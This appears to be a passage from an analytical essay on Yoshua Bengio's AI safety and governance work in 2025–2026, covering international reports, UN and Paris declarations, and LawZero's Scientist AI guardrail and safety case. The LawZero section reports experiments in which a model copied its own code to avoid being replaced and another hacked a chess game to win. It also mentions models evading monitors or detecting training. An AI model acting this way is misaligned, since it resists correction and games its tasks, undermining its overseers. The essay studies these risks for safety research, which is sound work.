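The first full edition ran to nearly 300 pages. A former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), according to an account of the February 2025 Paris summit published on AI for Good, a UN platform. The same account called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred practical tools to rules. The two key updates are far shorter, which partly answers the complaint about length. The complaint about fit is weaker, because a scientific assessment doesn't need to match the mood of the summit where ministers receive it.

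The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. People who already thought Bengio neglected present harms could reasonably see this as confirmation. In his foreword, Bengio says that the change followed extensive consultation and that careful analysis helps most at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest. The narrower scope also avoids duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel, which has a broader remit. That defence depends on the panel, which Bengio now also co-chairs, covering the topics the report dropped.

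However, the narrower scope differs from Bengio's own list of worries. The report still covers scams, sexual deepfakes and dependence on AI companions, but it has no separate section on the concentration of power, which he has called one of three global threats.

The report's contributors include well-known sceptics of fast AI takeover. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton was one of the writers, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are much more worried. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts, which gave them a chance to point out mistakes and to lobby, though the writers did not have to accept their comments.

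### Who uses it, and who does not

Researchers have used the report more visibly than governments have. CAISI's research programme used it as a first roadmap. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities for AI safety that Bengio helped write, also built on it. These uses shaped what scientists study. It is much harder to find a law that exists because of the report, though any influence on a law would be hard to trace because the report makes no recommendations.

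The United States did not back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. It had nominated a panel member for the first full report but is missing from the second edition's list, which still includes China. The loss is more political than scientific, since researchers at American universities helped write the text and the biggest American AI companies reviewed it.

### Writing the European code

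Between autumn 2024 and July 2025 Bengio also helped draft policy, which is outside the report's scope. He chaired one of the four working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. His group dealt with technical ways to reduce the most serious risks. The others covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, and governance inside companies.

The code places duties on companies rather than states, and its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. Those that sign promise to write a safety framework, assess each model for four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control), protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can choose whether to sign, but any that do not must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, which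 is mandatory.

Nearly a thousand participants commented on the drafts, and the final chapter combined the work of several groups, so nobody can confidently credit a particular clause to Bengio. The overlap with his role as chair of the safety report is clearer. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full report, was also a vice-chair of Bengio's working group, so the same small group was summarizing the evidence for the world and writing rules for Europe. That probably made the rules better informed, but it also made the two roles less separate than the disclaimer suggests.

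### The UN panel and the Security Council

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Bengio was one of the members and became a co-chair. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must summarize the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The safety report has a similar role, but the panel answers to the whole UN membership and covers benefits as well as dangers.

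On 23 September 2026 Bengio spoke at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council, where he argued for policies in his own name. "The race is not a law of nature", he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He argued that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to, but he did not want governments to count on them to do so.

Bengio named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as threats that no country can contain alone. He repeated his calls for licences and for developers to prove a system's safety to independent experts before training it and again before deploying it. He also wanted compulsory liability insurance, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. His audience was new too, because it included governments that could demand such rules together.

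Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in similar terms. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But Bengio wants independent experts to judge that evidence and wants companies to need a licence, while Altman described a duty on companies and called for common international standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

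At the meeting, the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Canadian Press reported that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Since the United States has a veto in the Security Council, the Council is very unlikely to adopt binding rules while the country holds that position.

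### What Canada and others called for in September

Two days before Bengio's speech, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint appeal. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had joined at launch. Mark Carney signed for Canada. By the next day, 21 countries had joined, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

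The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

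The appeal does not commit its signatories to pass laws. It calls on companies to adopt mandatory tests, but only governments can make tests mandatory, and it sets no deadline for them to do so. Exploring an institution also does not commit signatories to founding one. Even so, heads of government were now endorsing independent evaluation and international verification, both of which Bengio had advocated since 2023.

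Bengio did not sign the appeal, which was for political leaders, but he told the Security Council that it encouraged him. The signatories included Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, all middle powers he had named in March. Britain, Japan, Korea and New Zealand had not signed at launch. The Canadian Press reported that Carney had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, an idea somewhat closer to the institution in the appeal than anything in Canadian law is.

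In October, Bengio personally backed a stronger request when he and Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

### The Paris Call and compulsory audits

On 9 November 2026, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security alongside France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. This time companies signed as well, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Bengio signed for his nonprofit, LawZero. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories.

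The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover misuse in cyberattacks and weapons, as well as misalignment and loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. This would fix a problem for regulators, who cannot easily compare two models when each company has designed its own test.

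They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This is the firmest language in the declaration, but its force depends on where a company operates. In the EU it refers to an existing law, while Canada has no binding standard for frontier models, so companies there have very little to comply with.

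French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the talks, also wanted faster alerts about serious incidents, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but a shared test format could still be useful without penalties if the companies publish their results.

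Bengio signed the declaration but wanted more than it contained. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reported on 10 November that he had compared humanity to guinea pigs in a large experiment and criticized the lack of independent oversight. That month he called for mandatory independent audits of AI companies. The Paris Call already accepts evaluation by outsiders, but a company can avoid it by not signing. A legal duty would also apply to companies that did not sign, and auditors with a right of access would not have to rely on what a developer chose to show them. Lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the auditors and whether a bad audit result blocks a release.

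## LawZero and its research on safer AI, 2025 to 2026

As well as supporting laws, audits and treaties that would restrain the AI systems companies already build, Bengio has tried to build a different kind of system. According to Patriquin, he started in spring 2024, after deciding that public warnings were not enough. On 3 June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to continue the work. He stepped down as scientific director of Mila and became LawZero's president and scientific director.

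In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cited experiments in which AI models did things nobody had asked for. One model learned that a new version would replace it and copied its own code into the system where that version would run. Another was losing at chess and hacked the computer to win. Bengio traced such behaviour to training that teaches models to imitate and please people, so he wanted a system trained to do neither. He compared this system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

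### Governance, staff and early funding

LawZero began with more than 15 researchers. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, based in Mila's headquarters. Sam Ramadori, its co-president and executive director, hoped to have 100 within a year and well over 300 eventually. Its immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Ramadori told Patriquin that the staff would still celebrate if nobody bought it because other models had become so safe.

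In January 2026 LawZero appointed a board and a global advisory council, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Its other members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Bengio. Bengio said the board would help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to stop it from becoming "a tool of domination".

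According to LawZero (2025), its first donors included the investor Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter. The Gates Foundation later gave a major grant, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio.

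### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's proposed system is called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described it a few months before LawZero's launch. The system's world model would propose theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities.

The world model keeps competing theories and gives each a weight, which depends on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is:

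weight of a theory ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory)

Here L is the theory's length in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. The length depends on the language used to write the theory, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose that language.

The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Ordinary training has no such step, so if two explanations fit the data equally well, a network may settle on one and give an overconfident answer. This is dangerous if only the other explanation predicts harm.

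Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. More computing power should make the approximation more accurate. Bengio and colleagues therefore expected it to make Scientist AI safer, but expected it to make agents more dangerous. They conceded that researchers had tried these approximation methods only on specialized problems with short theories.

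Scientist AI is also designed to lack agency. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause a loss of control only if it has intelligence, goals and enough scope to act. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be answers to questions. It would not carry memories from one question to the next.

The system's answers can still change the world. An election forecast, for example, may affect how people vote. One proposed remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

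### An example of the guardrail

Scientist AI would check an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action causes harm. The guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's servers proposes to delete a folder of old files. The company wants to avoid permanently losing customer records. If the folder is a duplicate, deleting it carries a 1% chance of that harm. If it is the only copy, the chance is 60%. Both explanations fit the server logs equally well, but the only-copy explanation takes two more bits to describe, so it gets a quarter of the other's weight. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated risk is:

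0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128

With a limit of 5%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the more likely explanation would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the deletion.

An engineer then finds what looks like a second copy on another server. Suppose the chance of finding this is 95% if the folder is a duplicate and 5% if it is not. The weights become about 0.987 and 0.013, the estimated risk falls to 1.8%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

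The limit is a human choice. At 15%, the agent could have deleted the folder before anyone looked for another copy.

### Why Bengio became more optimistic

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but now he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. In April he told Wiblin that the change came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions about Scientist AI into precise conditions for safety.

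He had not yet published that mathematics, and his confidence was not based on tests of a working system. He was also confident only about preventing unintended loss of control. By April he thought a small group using AI to build a dictatorship was probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent the latter. His warning in September that "we're losing control" is compatible with this optimism, since companies were not building their agents his way.

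### The July 2026 safety case

In July, LawZero released a mathematical analysis of one component, a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely training is to accidentally produce a dangerous predictor.

Their argument depends on how developers prepare the data. Software would separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people said. If someone wrote on a web page that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the person made the claim. The predictor would then have to estimate whether the claim was true, and could explain the page by the writer's false belief. This should teach it to explain people's words without imitating them. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but do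 not provide a finished method.

Training must also never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then deliberately loses the game to make the prediction come true. Training on a fixed set of past data doesn't reward a predictor for making its forecasts come true. The predictor can still estimate the consequences of an action when asked, as a guardrail must.

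The guardrail in the safety case compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds one. The same comparison works for actions. If leaving the folder alone in the invented example carried a 1% risk, deleting it would multiply the odds of harm by about 14.5. The method is strict about rare disasters, because a rise from one in a million to about 15 in a million counts as much as the increase in that example. It is more lenient when harm is already likely, since a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

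Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Among randomly initialized predictors, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones at any level of training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

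The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes a finite *C* exists. The harder question is whether *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would cause serious harm only if it wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors are often related, so a predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery might approve most of those messages because of that single mistake.

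They argue that *C* should be small because training does not reward harmful consequences and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident.

For readers who doubt this, there is a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches an ideal one that draws the right conclusions from its data. The system is then safe if the ideal predictor would be safe behind the same guardrail, which is another assumption. Each answer might add an acceptably small risk, but thousands together might add a large one.

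The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, malicious prompts, or agents built on top of the predictor. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even an honest predictor can miss it. LawZero acknowledged in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the case was "not an absolute guarantee".

### What the experiments cover

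The safety case proposes experiments on Scientist AI but reports none. Testers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none would not prove it. Testers could also check whether a predictor answers consistently when they paraphrase or translate a question.

In experiments on existing language models, some LawZero researchers found that models can detect certain kinds of noise applied to their internal activations. The safety case cites this as a hint that a model might be able to detect when developers are training it. The finding supports Bengio's worry about current systems but is not evidence that his alternative works.

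A fairer test would compare Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. In April 2026, LawZero was planning to run this comparison with small models. It also planned to adapt existing open-weight models, which would produce results sooner but without the mathematical guarantees.

### Objections and Bengio's replies

According to Wiblin, critics doubt that Scientist AI would be as sound in practice as on paper. Bengio replies that anyone can examine the conditions behind its guarantees. He adds that companies are now playing "cat and mouse" with models that may learn to evade their monitors, so it would be foolish to put all the money into monitoring. That is a good reason to fund Scientist AI, though a much weaker one for relying on it before anyone has tested it.

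A network might also contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that his system might withhold what it knows but would not lie. A cautious guardrail could block an action when confidence is low, though this would cause more false alarms.

A user can also turn a predictor into an agent fairly easily, by asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues admitted this in 2025 and said that preventing it would take laws and security measures as well as technical guardrails.

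Bengio now wants to build agents this way because the market demands them. The system would estimate the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He believes the same mathematics can make such an agent safe, but the July paper does not show this.

When an agent chooses actions by their predicted success, its search may find actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Bengio responds that the agent and the guardrail would be the same model answering different questions, so neither would work against the other. This addresses deception better than it addresses unintentional errors. According to the safety case itself, a definition of harm that could withstand such a search would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

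Cost may be the hardest objection to answer. Training a frontier-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and critics fear it would arrive too late to matter. Bengio says it can use the same kinds of neural network and much of the same data as current models, need not cost more to train, and might reason better in unfamiliar situations.

Wiblin asked why companies were not investing in the idea if it could produce more capable AI. Bengio replied that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. He also said they did not really understand the idea because he had not yet published the mathematics, though this explanation has been less convincing since July.

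A guardrail could be ready sooner than a full agent, but according to the 2025 paper, it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a small model built by LawZero might not be able to supervise the most powerful agents. LawZero could avoid some of the cost by working with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their models. Bengio accepts that all of this may come too late, but told Wiblin that with such high stakes it would be "irrational not to give it a shot".

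### Money from Canada and Germany

In February 2026 Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September they committed up to C$300 million to the organization, as LawZero (2026) announced at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. This is a joint maximum, so LawZero may receive less, and the figure does not show how much each country will pay. The full amount would be six times CAISI's original five-year budget but far less than the billions needed for a frontier-scale model.

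LawZero plans to enlarge its research team and open an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). It will also set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

LawZero says that its nonprofit form insulates it from "market and government pressures". It has no shareholders to demand profits, but being a nonprofit protects it much less from governments that fund it. The new government funding could be several times what donors had given by April. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms", while LawZero wants AI to be a global public good.

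Bengio also chairs the federal advisory group on safe and secure AI, so he advises a government that funds his organization. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone has acted improperly. LawZero has some protection because it is funded by two governments and several private donors, and its board has an outside chair. But Bengio sits on that board, and its members could not easily replace a lost grant of this size. LawZero's independence will depend more on the terms of its funding, especially whether it can publish results that either government dislikes, and on whether Bengio recuses himself from the advisory group's discussions that affect LawZero.
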